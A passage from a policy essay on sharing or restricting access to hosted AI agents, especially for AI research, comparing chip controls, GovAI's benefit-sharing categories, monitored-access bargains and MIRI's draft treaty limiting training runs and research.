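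A recipient can reduce this dependence by keeping its code, data and experiment logs at home, maintaining a working open-weight alternative, and retaining researchers who understand what the agents have built. These measures require money and talent, and the countries that would gain most from hosted agents tend to have the least of both.

### How proposals treat AI research

Proposals for sharing or restricting advanced AI differ in whether they cover research. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than people.

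| Approach | What it restricts | Research by hosted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to American AI | As little as possible among partners | Left open |
| Tighter compute controls | Chips | Left open, though Anthropic's own terms and Fable 5 safeguards address it |
| Benefit sharing, as Clare and colleagues set it out | Nothing by itself | Left open |
| Model access in return for restraint | Whatever the recipient agrees to give up | Depends on the terms |
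| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some AI research | Covered in principle, because the ban applies to the research itself |

Advocates of wide access argue that countries will use somebody's AI, and that the United States is better off if they use its own. Froman notes that Washington has tried to bring as many allies and partners as possible onto American technology. The June cutoff and the limits on AI research worked against this. In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that Anthropic's safeguards had galvanized people who build open models. If customers leave for open-weight models, American providers lose the ability to meter, inspect or refuse their work. But broad access also supplies research labor to anyone who can pay. Its advocates generally discuss customers and market share, without distinguishing a hospital that uses a chatbot from a laboratory that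 uses agents to build a rival.

Anthropic argues for strong export controls on chips, but its *2028* paper does not consider a recipient that does its research with the other side's models. Hosted labor weakens the part of the argument that depends on running agents, though it may strengthen another part, because each additional chip is more useful to a recipient with many agents. A government that allows wide use of hosted agents would then have more reason to be strict about chips. Chips are also easier to control in some respects, since officials can count them without reading anyone's code.

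Anthropic's conduct suggests it does not think chip controls are enough. If scarce compute made research labor useless to Chinese developers, the company would gain little by refusing to help them with training software. It may want extra protection, or, as Lambert and other critics suspect, it may want to keep its lead. The Fable 5 safeguards are the clearest case so far of a rule written for hosted research labor, but they bind only one provider.

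Clare and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three things that leading countries could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, or part of the money made from AI. They might do this to support economic development, to help other countries become technologically independent, or to win partners for international rules. Hosted agents are of doubtful value to a country that wants independence, because they could help it develop its own models only for as long as the provider allowed it. A share of the proceeds doesn't carry that risk, and the recipient can decide whether to spend it on agents, researchers or chips.

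The categories don't specify whether access to a system includes permission to use it for AI research. That permission may be the most valuable part of the offer. Access for medicine and education is a useful service, but a country that may also use the agents to work on its own training code gets something close to a share in AI development. If an agreement doesn't specify whether AI research is permitted, it could give away much more than its negotiators intended, or lead the recipient to believe it had received more than the provider would allow.

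Monitored access could also be part of a bargain in which the recipient gives up large training runs or accepts inspections. Unlike chip shipments, monitored access would let the provider see much of the recipient's research as it happened. The provider would not see work that the recipient did with its own models, so the logs could reveal a violation but not rule one out.

Neither side can be sure that the other will keep such a bargain. The recipient could take the early gains in algorithms and then break the agreement, losing only access to later models. The provider could cut off the agents after the recipient had let its own program decline. The June case makes the fear of a cutoff more reasonable, because foreign customers lost Fable over a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers, not over anything the customers had done. A recipient asked to give up training runs would probably want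 notice before any cutoff, a neutral body to judge alleged violations, and the right to resume its own program if access ended. The provider might prefer to start with narrow access and extend it each year that the recipient kept its promises.

MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. It would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

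The ban on research follows from the limit on training. If algorithms improved by 2.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the frontier, then in about six years a training run of 10^24 operations would match one of 10^26 operations with today's methods. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Progress at smaller scales has been slower, but abundant agents could speed it up. A treaty that capped compute but ignored research would therefore weaken every year, whether humans or AIs did the research.

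Enforcement would be hardest for research that needs the least hardware. The speedrun that produced Muon uses eight H100s, half the draft's threshold. MIRI would let people keep using existing AI systems, so hosted agents capable of forbidden research would remain in service. Providers would have to refuse requests for such research themselves, using classifiers much like Anthropic's, which would have the same trouble telling AI research from ordinary programming. Inspectors could examine the providers' logs, but they would have no such record for someone who ran a downloaded open-weight model on a small cluster.
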